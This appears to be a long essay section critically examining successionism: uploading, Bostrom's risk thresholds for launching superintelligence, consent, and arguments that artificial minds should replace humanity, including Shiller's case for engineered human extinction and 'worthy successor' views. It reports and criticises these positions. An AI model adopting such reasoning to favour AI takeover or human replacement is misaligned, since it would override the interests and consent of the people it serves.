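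That observation shows that a person does not need to keep the same atoms. It doesn't show that the pattern is enough, because ordinary replacement takes place inside a living organ that never stops working. Moravec's surgery is a better argument because it keeps the process going throughout. But the patient's testimony is weaker evidence than it appears, because the program makes her say whatever the tissue would have made her say. She would report no change even if her experience were fading away, so her tests with the button will not reassure someone who doubts that a program can be conscious.

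### Two copies and one original

Suppose the surgeon scans the whole brain, starts the program and leaves the tissue alone. The program and the patient now have the same memories and character. If being the patient just means having her pattern, both of them are the patient, and so they are the same person as each other. But they plainly are not, since either could die while the other lived. According to Faruque, Kurzweil asked readers in 1999 whether the mind produced by a brain scan would be the same individual as the person in the scanner.

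One possible repair is to say that the copy is the patient only if the original no longer exists. Oddly, destroying the woman on the operating table would then turn the program into her without changing anything about the program. It is hard to see why this should reassure her that she would survive.

The duplication case also affects the gradual surgery, because the finished program is the same whether the surgeon cuts away the brain layer by layer or leaves it intact. Anyone who thinks the patient survives in the computer after the first procedure but not the second must believe that something other than the pattern matters, such as the unbroken physical process. In his essay on the singularity, Chalmers was more confident in gradual replacement than in copying for a similar reason.

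In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. In one version the machine damages the traveller's heart but does not kill him at once, and he can talk to his replica before he dies. Parfit accepted that the two are different people. He argued that what we care about in survival is the continuation of our memories, intentions and character, and that these can continue in two successors even though one person cannot be identical to both. The dying traveller should therefore think of his replica's future as about as good as ordinary survival.

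Parfit's reply removes the contradiction, but it does not offer much to someone who wants to live for ever. The links he thought important come in degrees and weaken over time. After a thousand years of editing out fears and bad habits, the being that began as Kurzweil might have very few links left to the man who made the first backup. Parfit also found that his view made his own death seem less bad, which is consoling but also makes immortality less urgent. Many people will still agree with the traveller on Earth that he is about to die. An experiment couldn't settle the matter, because the replica would remember stepping into the machine whether or not the traveller had survived.

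### What advocates have done about it

Some people have put money into these hopes by signing cryonics contracts, which commit an organisation to cool and store the customer's body or head after legal death. Customers may hope that doctors will revive the same brain, so they don't have to accept the pattern view. Max More, the founder of the Extropians, later ran Alcor, one of the largest cryonics providers.

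The American start-up Nectome has worked on chemically preserving brain tissue so precisely that somebody might later read the mind from its structure. The preserved tissue could hardly come back to life, so the customer can benefit only if a reconstruction counts as her. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, joined Nectome's waiting list. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, a critical essay from July 2026, overstates this when it reports that he has signed up to have his brain uploaded when he dies, since Nectome has no way of uploading anyone. Altman did tell The New Yorker in 2016 that the “full-on-crazy version” of merging with machines was uploading our brains into the cloud, and added, “I’d love that.”

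Altman gave a different reason for merging with machines in his best-known statement on the subject, the 2017 blog post *The Merge*, which does not mention living longer. He argued that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will all come unless humanity destroys itself first. He expected two species that both want to be dominant to fight, and so called merging “probably our best-case scenario”. Without merging, he thought, humans might face the worse outcome of serving as the “biological bootloader for digital intelligence” (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one) and then fading into a side branch of evolution.

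The argument assumes that AI systems would want to dominate, and it gives no reason why people who had merged would get on with people who had not. Altman has also defined the merge very loosely. He said it could mean electrodes in the brain, or that we all become “really close friends with a chatbot”, which would not keep anyone alive. In June 2025 he still wrote that “the merge happens slowly”, as TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* reported. By May 2026 he was saying that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people and “not entities to replace them”.

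He also has a commercial interest in the idea. According to *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), a hostile anonymous blog post, OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's brain-computer interface company, in January 2026. That doesn't show he is insincere, but an investor's public enthusiasm is weaker evidence of his private hopes than a place on Nectome's list.

In June 2025 Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, said “Well, I don’t know”, and complained that the question contained many others. Douthat then asked whether the human race should survive, and Thiel answered “Yes”, adding that he would also like us to “radically solve these problems”. Heer (2025) reproduced the exchange in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*.

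Heer concluded that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are sick of the human species. Thiel's hesitation is striking, but he did answer yes, and Heer reports that he then talked about solving the problem of death. Douthat had just been asking about successor species and mergers of mind and machine, so the question may have seemed less simple to Thiel than it does in isolation. *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (Cannon, 2025) notes that Thiel also criticised transhumanism in the interview for falling short of the Christian vision of transformation. CBMW (2025), an American evangelical organisation, quotes his complaint that transhumanism changes the body but not the soul. In these remarks, Thiel wants human beings to change a great deal and live much longer, but he expresses no wish for machines to replace us.

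### How much risk a longer life is worth

The hope of a longer life becomes an argument for haste once someone attaches numbers to it. Suppose a person has 40 years left, and would have 1,000 if superintelligence went well and none if it went badly. If she wants only to maximise her expected years, she should accept the gamble as long as the risk of death is below

1 − 40/1000 = 96%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that superintelligence could keep death rates at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On that assumption, he calculates that building it would raise the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below about 97%. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because the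 player was not already dying. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes.

The result depends heavily on how much the extra years are worth. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting for someone with 40 years left.

| If superintelligence goes well | Highest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, each twice as good as now | 98.6% |
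| 1,400 years, each as good as now | 97.1% |
| 1,000 years, each as good as now | 96% |
| 1,000 years, worth only 80 ordinary years in total | 50% |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 60 years, because ageing remains unsolved | 33.3% |

The rows for 60 years and for undiscounted lives of 1,400 years are Bostrom's figures. The discounted row follows from his assumptions. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today, so 40 expected years count as about 18.2 present years and 1,400 as about 32.6. The limit is therefore 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. This agrees with his results for the case where safety never improves, in which discounting at this rate makes an immediate launch worthwhile at a risk of 20% but never at 50%. The well-known 97% limit applies only without discounting, when people care about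 their nine-hundredth year as much as about next year.

The 50% row is a coin flip between doubling one's remaining life and dying at once, and Bostrom says that few people would take it. He therefore assumes that each additional year is worth somewhat less than the one before, using a typical value from health economics. Under that assumption, a person would accept a risk of up to about 40% to double her remaining life. But without time discounting she would still accept about 93% for 1,400 years, so the adjustment barely changes the headline figure. The health economics value is also based on people's choices about ordinary spans of health, and nobody has observed a choice about a life of a thousand years.

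Other evidence in the paper makes it doubtful that real people would gamble in this way. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He uses the study to show that old people still value living longer, but it also suggests that they are very reluctant to give up time they already expect to have, even for better health.

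### When to launch

Most people think there are options between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. Most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait, much as a patient might wait for a better surgeon at the risk of dying in the meantime. In his basic model, a person with 40 years left has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, while safety research steadily lowers the risk of catastrophe.

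If the research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, and future years are not discounted, his assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, whatever its starting level. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. This gain would be roughly cancelled by the 2.5% chance of dying during that year and so losing an 81% chance of a very long life. The wait is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and about eight months if it starts at 20%.

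Bostrom emphasises that most of the optimal delays are short, but this is partly because safety research goes well in those cases. If research removes only 1% of the remaining risk each year and the initial risk is 50%, launching at once is optimal without discounting. With discounting at 3%, the optimal wait is 29 years, or 76 years if the initial risk is 80%. Someone in middle age today would probably be dead by then. A person with ordinary impatience and pessimistic views about safety research could therefore read the same tables as an argument for a very long pause.

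His more elaborate models assume that safety research will speed up greatly for a while once researchers can study the finished system and use it to help them. This leads to his slogan “swift to harbor, slow to berth”, which means developing the technology quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. The advice depends on that assumption. It also requires whoever gets there first to be willing to stop, and Bostrom notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart. He lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire, for instance by driving the work into military programmes, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

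### If future people count

All these calculations count only people who are already alive. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which also counts everyone who might come to exist. His earlier work mostly took the impersonal perspective. In “Astronomical Waste” (2003) he argued that even a very long delay in developing technology could be justified if it made existential catastrophe less likely.

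If humanity's descendants could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that future, so it would be worth accepting to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Someone with 40 years left would probably lose everything in a delay of even half a century. People who agree on the size of the danger can therefore disagree about whether to hurry simply because they differ on whose lives to include.

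In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic objected that the paper's moral premise determines its answer and the formal analysis adds nothing of substance. He argued that, on Bostrom's assumptions, it would hardly matter if everyone became infertile so long as they lived out happy lives, whereas practically any politician would call that a catastrophe. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future, so the person-affecting view is the less bad approximation of how societies actually decide. He also defended working out what follows from a single moral theory without endorsing it.

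Both of them have a point. Governments neglect the distant future, but people who neglect it can still want humanity to have one, and a calculation that counts only years of life leaves out that wish. The critic was also right about the prose. Bostrom often writes as if his conclusions held unconditionally, and he headed the table of risk limits with the word "acceptable", which makes it easy for readers to take 97% as a recommendation.

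### Who agreed to the gamble

The comparison with surgery fails because a surgeon operates on one patient, who has consented, while an AI developer would be operating on eight billion people. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Olle Häggström, who has also written on the risks of advanced AI, objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population rather than of everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of being killed in exchange for living to 1,000.

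Bostrom's premises do suggest the reply that a ban also affects people who did not choose it. Someone with a terminal illness might gladly take a risk that her healthy neighbours forbid. But although people would die of the diseases they already have during a delay, the living could reconsider it every year. If a few people launched and failed, they would kill everyone, including those who would have refused the risk, and leave nobody to reconsider.

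There is also no single launch date that is best for everyone. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. In his basic model, with research removing a tenth of the risk each year, someone who can expect to live another 10 years should favour launching once the risk falls to about 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it is about 13%. He argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should therefore move faster. A twenty-year-old might reasonably object that this exposes her to nearly four times the risk she would choose, so that others can have a last chance at a longer life.

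The conflict is even sharper when a few people decide for everyone. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) estimated, to his surprise, that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble even for humanity as a whole. Selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept much higher risks. He concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger. For example, a technique that cut the risk from 99% to 50% could persuade a selfish developer to launch a system he would otherwise have been too frightened to use.

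### How much the hope explains

Kurzweil has written several books about his hope of living for ever. The Extropians and the young Yudkowsky expressed the same hope in the movement's early documents. Altman has said he would love to be uploaded, though he publicly argues for merging with machines as a way to avoid conflict. Thiel talks about death as a problem to solve. All of them have said publicly that they want much longer lives.

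Critics go further and attribute motives to billionaires as a class. The Nation, drawing on the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, describes uploading as a way for billionaires to escape a world they are destroying, and asserts that they would never allow the masses to join them. Its evidence is gated communities and bunkers, which show that rich people like to be separate but not what they would do with a technology that does not exist. Critics can reasonably ask who would own the computers that ran people's minds without guessing at anyone's motives.

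People who want to live for ever disagree about how quickly to build superintelligence. Yudkowsky has looked forward to a “glorious transhumanist future”, and he now wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Bostrom observes that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. They hope for much the same future as Kurzweil, but they regard death as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. At that level of risk, launching it may not be worthwhile even by Bostrom's simplest calculation.

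The self-interested case is also a poor argument for replacing humanity. Its entire benefit comes from people staying alive, so human extinction counts only as a loss. Häggström also distinguishes the two, noting that Bostrom has not joined those who favour replacement.

Some advocates of replacement do not appear to need any prospect of surviving themselves. Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called digital life the “natural and desirable next step” in cosmic evolution, a reason that concerns the cosmos rather than his own lifespan, though he also imagines people merging with AI. Yudkowsky's Shiva-Singularity offered no hope of survival. Daniel Faggella thinks humanity should be willing to give way to a sufficiently valuable AI, which a person determined to live for ever would have to refuse.

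## The argument that artificial minds deserve to succeed us

People who welcome replacement but do not expect to live through it need a reason that does not depend on their own future. Advocates have offered four: that AIs would be our children, that preferring humans is a prejudice, that a world of artificial minds could contain far more happiness than ours, and that an AI with the right qualities would be worth more than we are. These arguments have different premises, and a person can accept any of them while rejecting the rest, but people discussing succession tend to confuse them and answer an objection to one with a defense of another.

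### Machines as descendants

Moravec's *Mind Children* makes the argument from descent, which treats artificial minds as humanity's children. Moravec expected robots to carry on human culture and then, like grown children, to leave and seek their own fortunes while their ageing parents faded away. On this view, humanity would lose no more than a family does when the grandparents die.

The economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he observes that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones. If AIs are descendants, we are wrong to treat them as rivals. Hanson bases his claim that they are on the general theory of Darwinian selection, under which selection favours anything that tends to cause later things with the same tendency,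 and those later things are its descendants. DNA is only one way of passing on such a tendency. Human evolution has mostly been cultural for hundreds of thousands of years, he says, so people who pick up your habits count as your descendants whether or not they are related to you.

Hanson accepts the odd result that if you kick a pebble into other pebbles and they roll the same way, they are technically your descendants, though not valuable ones, because they share few of your features and soon stop. A novel that leads other authors to write similar novels has descendants too. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from you, most need your support, do the least harm to your other descendants, and are the most likely to spread in a wide range of circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these criteria because they are absorbing nearly everything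 in our culture that they can.

The pebbles show that a thing can be my descendant and deserve nothing from me. Hanson's moral argument therefore depends entirely on his ranking, which is not part of the theory of selection. That theory describes what evolved creatures tend to do, not what they should do. One reader of his essay replied that instinct and tradition have taught people to care about biological descendants, and that applying the word to AIs does not extend that concern to them. Another replied that people are attached to particular human beings and to humanity, and rarely care about descendants merely as descendants. If a mother met a stranger who resembled her more than her daughter did, she would not transfer her love to the stranger.

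Taken at face value, Hanson's own ranking also favours AIs that live beside our grandchildren over AIs that supplant them. Human children inherit both our culture and our genes, and an AI that left no room for them would do enormous harm to our other descendants. Hanson says that future AIs are not coexisting rivals, but once they exist they will use the same land and energy as people, and whether they are rivals will depend on how they behave.

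The argument is stronger against people who want the future to stay like the present. Our biological descendants may share very few of our values in ten thousand years, and most of us can accept that. Someone who wants permanent control over machine successors, but would never want it over their great-grandchildren, needs to explain the difference. The computer scientist Richard Sutton makes a similar point when he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a misbehaving child. But someone can accept that their descendants will change and still object to machines replacing those descendants.

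John Danaher takes a milder view in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that creating artificial offspring could give our own lives more meaning, partly because it would help secure a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that go on after we die. This argument doesn't give people a reason to stop having biological children.

### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

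Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species. *Science and Speciesism*, a philosophical paper, dates the term to the 1970s and credits the Australian philosopher Peter Singer with popularising it. Critics of speciesism hold that comparable interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species. Singer used the idea to defend animals, and Larry Page reportedly used it to defend machines in a quarrel with Elon Musk that has become the best-known anecdote about successionism.

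In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander quotes a Business Insider account in which Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, and Musk answered that he was indeed pro-human. Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

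Musk is a poor witness on this point. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and told the jury that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult. A story in which he founded OpenAI to protect humanity helped his case. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told", so he may now be remembering his retellings rather than the event. Accounts of how the friendship ended also differ. Business Insider reported that the disagreement about AI apparently ended it, whereas Musk testified that Page stopped speaking to him after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first chief scientist.

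The MIT physicist Max Tegmark supports part of this account. Page's remark about the next step in cosmic evolution comes from Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, in which he recalled Page arguing the point passionately. Most readers know this indirectly. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* summarises a Wall Street Journal essay that summarised the book. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which draws on the same essay, moves the conversation to 2017, the year the book came out. Its excerpt adds that Page thought it wrong to restrain digital minds and wanted to let the best minds win. Neither Roytburg nor Landymore includes a comment from Page. It seems fairly safe to say that Page welcomed digital life and thought Musk biased towards humans, but the source for the remark that extinction would be fine is Musk.

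Even if Page did say it, the principle of equal consideration would not support him. If a conscious AI's interests matter as much as a person's, then a person's interests matter as much as the AI's, and an AI that killed eight billion people would have done something monstrous. Musk could object to being wiped out without being biased. The charge works only against someone who would give a machine's equal suffering less weight, or who would prefer a human future even if replacement harmed nobody. Many people do have that preference, and they need to defend it on grounds other than the wrongness of killing.

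### Can people favour their own kind?

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the most influential answer in *The Human Prejudice*. He begins by denying that there is any cosmic point of view from which human beings could be important or insignificant. Human beings are important to us, and a person who favours them need not claim more than that.

Williams then takes up the comparison with racism. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. By contrast, people who hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building rush to help without checking anyone's intelligence, and they openly give "it's a human being" as their reason. Williams concedes that the preference for human beings could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

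Williams has a stronger argument against critics who reject species as a standard. They usually substitute properties such as self-awareness or rationality. If those properties matter because we value them, then humanity matters too, because we also value humanity. If they matter because it is simply better for the universe to contain them, the critic is relying on the cosmic point of view again. This is a bigger problem for successionists than for Singer, whose concern is suffering. When Page speaks of a desirable next step in cosmic evolution, he ranks forms of life on the scale that Williams rejects.

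Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist, objects that being human just means having certain chromosomes or being able to interbreed, and that neither is morally important. He argues that if we discovered that half the population was made of silicon, we would hardly care, so species cannot be what matters to us. In *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), the philosopher Christopher Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of humanity, which is richer than the biological classification and older than genetics. The silicon half would still be human in that sense.

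Grau's reply saves Williams's argument but weakens it as an objection to succession. If neighbours made of silicon can be human in the sense that counts, then perhaps so can uploaded people, or machines that have grown up among us and shared our lives. Human partiality would then protect a shared way of life rather than a type of body, and it could extend to some artificial minds, though presumably not to ones whose arrival ended that way of life.

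Savulescu and Singer also reject Williams's attack on the ideal observer, an imaginary judge who weighs everyone's suffering equally. Williams thought that anyone who felt all that suffering would want to annihilate the planet. Singer answered that the observer would feel the happiness as well. Grau thinks that no amount of happiness would console such a being, and he compares the case to Dostoevsky's question whether one would build a perfect world on the torture of a single child. Singer's answer seems stronger. A human being would go mad in the observer's position, which shows that we cannot feel impartially but leaves open whether we should sometimes judge impartially. In *The ethical credentials of partiality*, John Cottingham raises a greater worry about impartial judgement, that an impartial spectator who wanted only to maximise welfare might decide to eliminate or enslave "low grade"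 individuals. The argument for replacement applies that reasoning to the whole human species.

Williams also anticipated the idea of superior successors. He imagined benevolent and far-sighted aliens who know our history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Someone committed to strictly impartial principles might have to agree, and could not trust any reluctance they felt, because it might be another self-serving prejudice. Williams wrote that the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

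Scott Alexander tells a similar story about an alien fleet that plans to kill us and take the Earth's resources. He thinks even Page would fight back, although the aliens are cleverer than we are and presumably conscious. He explains this by our rights to life, liberty and property, and says that aliens who want to kill us are not as superior as they think. Rights are a less contentious basis for resistance than species loyalty, but they protect people only from attack. If humanity dwindled peacefully because each generation had fewer children, nobody's rights need be violated, and anyone who still objected would have to rely on something like Williams's view.

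Nina Panickssery, a critic of successionism, defends that objection in *Why I am not a successionist*. She grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that requires biological humans. Her opposition comes from a preference for her own kind, which she compares to love of family. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks successionists ask everyone to do roughly that. She accepts very gradual change, where each generation arises from the last and endorses the next, as when apes evolved into humans. She contrasts this with chimps who raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

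Panickssery describes her preference as biologically hardwired. A commenter replied that he has a hardwired urge to hurt his opponents and works hard to suppress it. So a preference's biological origin cannot justify it. She has to add that she endorses it on reflection, and most people do endorse loving their families. Her argument gives a neutral outsider no reason to prefer humans, and she more or less accepts this when she says it would be odd to expect other people to prefer her family to their own. But she thinks most people share her preference for having descendants, although she also believes that a large part of the AI safety community endorses replacement by a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI.

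Partiality has limits. A parent may save their own child before a stranger's, but may not kill the stranger's child to benefit their own. By the same reasoning, a preference for humanity can justify declining to create our replacements, or saving a person before a machine in an emergency, but not cruelty to artificial minds that already exist and can suffer.

### A world with more happiness in it

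*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the American philosopher Derek Shiller, gives the most careful argument that we ought to let artificial minds replace us. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds like ours in every morally relevant respect, including consciousness, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human vices and frailties such as cruelty, disease and ageing.

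Shiller's moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should make the lives of future people much better whenever we can do so with fairly little sacrifice, even if this changes who those people will be. He supports it with a less controversial principle, that we should not enrich ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. Most people think it wrong to keep heating the planet for our own benefit, even though the people who suffer from it would not have existed if we had behaved differently. Because our choices affect who comes into existence, the rule cannot be that we must not harm particular future people. It has to be that we must not choose the future with less well-being, and Shiller argues that this is hard to distinguish from a requirement to choose the future with more.

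Shiller argues that human lives are far from the best possible, and that the land, energy and materials they require could instead support artificial creatures with better lives. Once that is possible, he concludes, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race". He rules out force and suicide. Humanity would shrink gradually, and the last people would have their artificial progeny for company. He calls this the good and decent thing to do, but leaves open whether it is an obligation.

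He answers the obvious objections with some ingenuity. If struggle and imperfection give life depth, designers can give artificial creatures the ideal amount of both. Even if medicine could perfect human beings, they would still need farmland and space. If variety is valuable, artificial minds could vary more than we do, and a few humans could live on in communities kept for diversity's sake. This last concession means that his argument supports replacing nearly everybody but does not require human extinction.

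Some arithmetic shows what the argument needs. Suppose the Earth can support either 8 billion humans or 100 billion digital minds whose lives are just as good, and that the digital minds are either all conscious or all empty. Let p be the probability that they are conscious. On the total view in population ethics, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, replacement has the higher expected value when

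p × 100 billion > 8 billion, or p > 8%.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have argued that digital minds might also benefit far more than humans from the same resources, which would lower the threshold further. They did not conclude that such minds should replace humans, and they warned that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity, while ignoring their interests could be a moral catastrophe.

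Other views in population ethics give different thresholds. The table shows the probability of machine consciousness above which each view favours replacement, counting a world without any conscious experience as worth zero.

| View | Digital lives as good as ours | Digital lives twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 8% | 4% |
| Total welfare above a minimum, set at half the welfare of a human life | 8% | 2.7% |
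| Extra lives count for less and less (value grows with the square root of the population) | 28% | 14% |
| Average welfare | never | 50% |
| Welfare of people already alive | never | never |

Setting a minimum, which philosophers call a critical level, does not help defenders of humanity here, because it cuts the value of human lives as well as digital ones. An average view blocks replacement only if digital lives are no better than ours, and Shiller assumes that they will be much better. The person-affecting view in the last row, which underlies Bostrom's calculations about timing, is a more dependable objection. On this view, replacement could be good only if it somehow benefited people now alive. But the view also makes it hard to explain what is wrong with ruining the climate for people born two centuries from now, and Shiller says it has few adherents.

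The 8% result also depends on being neutral about risk. At a probability of 10%, the expected number of worthwhile lives is 10 billion, which is more than 8 billion. But there is a 90% chance of a planet full of machines and no experience of any kind. On the total view, the bet is still worth taking, which many people would consider a reason to doubt the view.

Replacement is irreversible, though, which gives a reason to wait even on the total view. Suppose a century of research would settle whether digital minds are conscious, and either humans or digital minds would then have the Earth for another 999 centuries. If p is 50%, waiting for the answer and replacing people only if it is yes does about 8% better than replacing everyone today, because it removes the risk of ending up with nothing. Immediate replacement is better only if p is above about 98.9%. The 8% threshold for replacement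 applies to someone who must decide now and can never learn more. It is far from certain that research could answer the question, as this calculation assumes, but even a modest chance of an answer would favour delay.

Shiller's premises also have weaknesses. Developers train current AI systems on human writing and cannot select the systems' traits one at a time, so leaving out our vices may not be easy. His principle applies only if we would lose comparatively little, and he argues that the last generation need not despair. But if most people badly want their families and their species to continue, ending both would be a very great loss to them, so Panickssery's preference matters here even for someone who thinks it carries no weight against impartial value.

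He rejects force and says that nobody should lose the freedom to have natural children, which makes the plan hard to carry out. If 99% of people agreed to have none and the remaining 1%, some 80 million, kept growing by 1% a year, their descendants would number 8 billion in about 460 years. Voluntary replacement would require nearly everyone's consent in every generation. Without it, the result would be either coercion or a planet that humans and machines continue to share.

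Shiller allows that readers may find the conclusion so unwelcome that they treat the argument as a reductio and reject one of its premises. He suggests three candidates: that we can create artificial minds and know that we have, that nothing in human beings is irreplaceable, and that we owe a great deal to future generations. He does not seriously consider the objection that people may reasonably prefer their own kind. He attributes our attachment to humanity to bias and asks us to set it aside, which assumes without argument that Williams was wrong.

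### What would make a successor worthy?

The argument so far leaves open what the successors would be like, but some of the most prominent advocates favour only certain kinds. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, thinks humanity should give way to what he calls a "worthy successor". His two main requirements are that the AI be conscious and that it have what he calls autopoiesis, an ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. (Biologists use the word for the way a living thing continually makes and maintains itself.) Faggella thinks that most of what is valuable in the universe is still undiscovered, and that a worthy successor would discover it. An unconscious machine that killed everyone and then stagnated would fail both tests, so he can oppose most of the AI takeovers that other people fear.

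Scott Alexander is more sympathetic to humanity and lists more qualities that a successor should have. He contrasts two stories. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, quarrel over politics, make art we could not understand and remember us fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips. He would call the first outcome basically fine and the second a catastrophe. He thinks the difference lies in consciousness, the existence of many distinct individuals, and art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He does not expect all of these to come automatically with intelligence. A paperclip maximiser would study physics because it is useful. But music may be a by-product of how human brains work, and a system that developers optimise ruthlessly for one goal might have no use for it.

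Faggella and Alexander agree that a successor should be conscious, but Alexander also requires individuality. A single mind spread across the galaxy could satisfy Faggella completely by being conscious and endlessly inventive, but it would have nobody to love or argue with. Alexander also considers how the successor behaves towards us. He says he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace us by force. For him, a machine's taking the Earth from us would be strong evidence that it was unworthy of it.

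He also doubts one comforting variant, in which people merge with AI and so share in its worth. He notes that humans have never merged with their cars or laptops, and that there is no demand for swords implanted in people's arms, though surgeons could do it. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, teams of chess grandmasters and computers beat computers alone, but then the humans stopped adding anything. He expects cyborgs to have a similarly temporary advantage over AI alone, which may end before merging is possible.

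Conditional worth is the most reasonable of the four arguments, because it gives its advocates grounds for rejecting a bad successor. But it depends heavily on its conditions, and Faggella's second requirement is so open-ended that a system could satisfy it by developing powers that no human would recognise as good. He told the Wall Street Journal, as Landymore reports, that opposable thumbs will not be the eternal seat of all moral value. Panickssery would agree with that. She disagrees about whether humans should choose to end their own line once something more valuable is available, and listing the successor's good qualities does not resolve that disagreement.

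Alexander thinks the kind of AI he would be comfortable leaving the future to will not appear by default, and that making one takes the same work as making an AI that people can trust. Sincere believers in worthy succession should therefore want most of the safety research that its opponents want, at least until someone can show that a candidate meets the conditions.

### The possibility that nobody is there

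All four arguments are much weaker if machines have no conscious experience. Moravec's children would be elaborate recordings, Page's digital life would have no interests to consider, and Shiller's utopia would have no one to enjoy it.

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, presented at one of the main machine-learning conferences, argue that this is the case. They imagine an AI that begs for its continued existence and a silent pre-term infant who depends on an incubator, with power for only one of them. They would unplug the AI. Their reasoning has several steps:

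- Physicalism, the view that reality is fundamentally physical, cannot explain why any arrangement of matter should have experiences.
- It is simpler to treat experience as fundamental, and the physical world as the way it appears from outside.
- Within such a world, the outward sign of an individual subject is a living body that continually maintains itself against decay.
- An AI system is not such a body, so it is "at best a functional mimic".

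They compare particular sensations to waves and the process of staying alive to the pool beneath. The pool can be still, as in dreamless sleep, but waves cannot exist without it.

The argument depends on its third step, which doesn't follow from the first two. Someone could hold that experience is fundamental and still expect it to form a subject in a sufficiently complex machine. Bekkers and Ciaunica say that the empirical evidence doesn't settle the choice between these philosophies, and that they choose on grounds of coherence and simplicity. The verdict they call "definitive" is therefore only as firm as the philosophy behind it. They could be right, and their case is a good reason not to assume machine consciousness by default, but they have not shown it to be impossible.

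They also leave a loophole that might appeal to Faggella. If self-maintenance is the mark of a subject, an artificial organism that built, repaired and fed itself would be harder to rule out than a program running in a data centre. A successor that had to survive for millions of years without us would need many of those abilities, and under their framework the question would be whether it was truly alive.

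Shiller answers doubts about whether artificial minds are conscious by analogy with animals. If an artificial mind behaves as we do because of processes similar to ours, we have the same sort of reason to think it has experiences as we have with a dog. He adds that a sceptic who relies on this doubt has not answered the moral question, and would have to face it if the science changed. That is fair, and it is why Williams and Panickssery do not rely on this doubt. But the analogy is weaker for present systems than for dogs, because present systems learned to express pain from millions of written descriptions of it.

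Successionists would have trouble proving that an AI is conscious. What an AI says about its inner life is very weak evidence while it learns from people who describe theirs. If an unconscious mimic would plead for its life as readily as a conscious machine, the pleading should not change our estimate of whether an AI is conscious. Moravec's gradual brain surgery would not settle the question either, since the patient's testimony has the same weakness. Researchers could look inside the machine for the kinds of processing that matter in theories of consciousness, but most such tests rely on the assumption that the right processing is enough for consciousness, which Bekkers and Ciaunica deny.

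A better test would use a system that had never encountered any talk of feelings or awareness. If it began, unprompted, to wonder why it felt like something to be itself, copying could not explain it. Someone who thought machine consciousness 20% likely, and expected conscious systems to pass this test three times as often as mimics, would raise that estimate to about 43% after a pass. To reach the 98.9% at which replacing humanity immediately is better than waiting a century, a conscious system would have to be about 350 times as likely to pass as a mimic, and no one has proposed a test that comes close.

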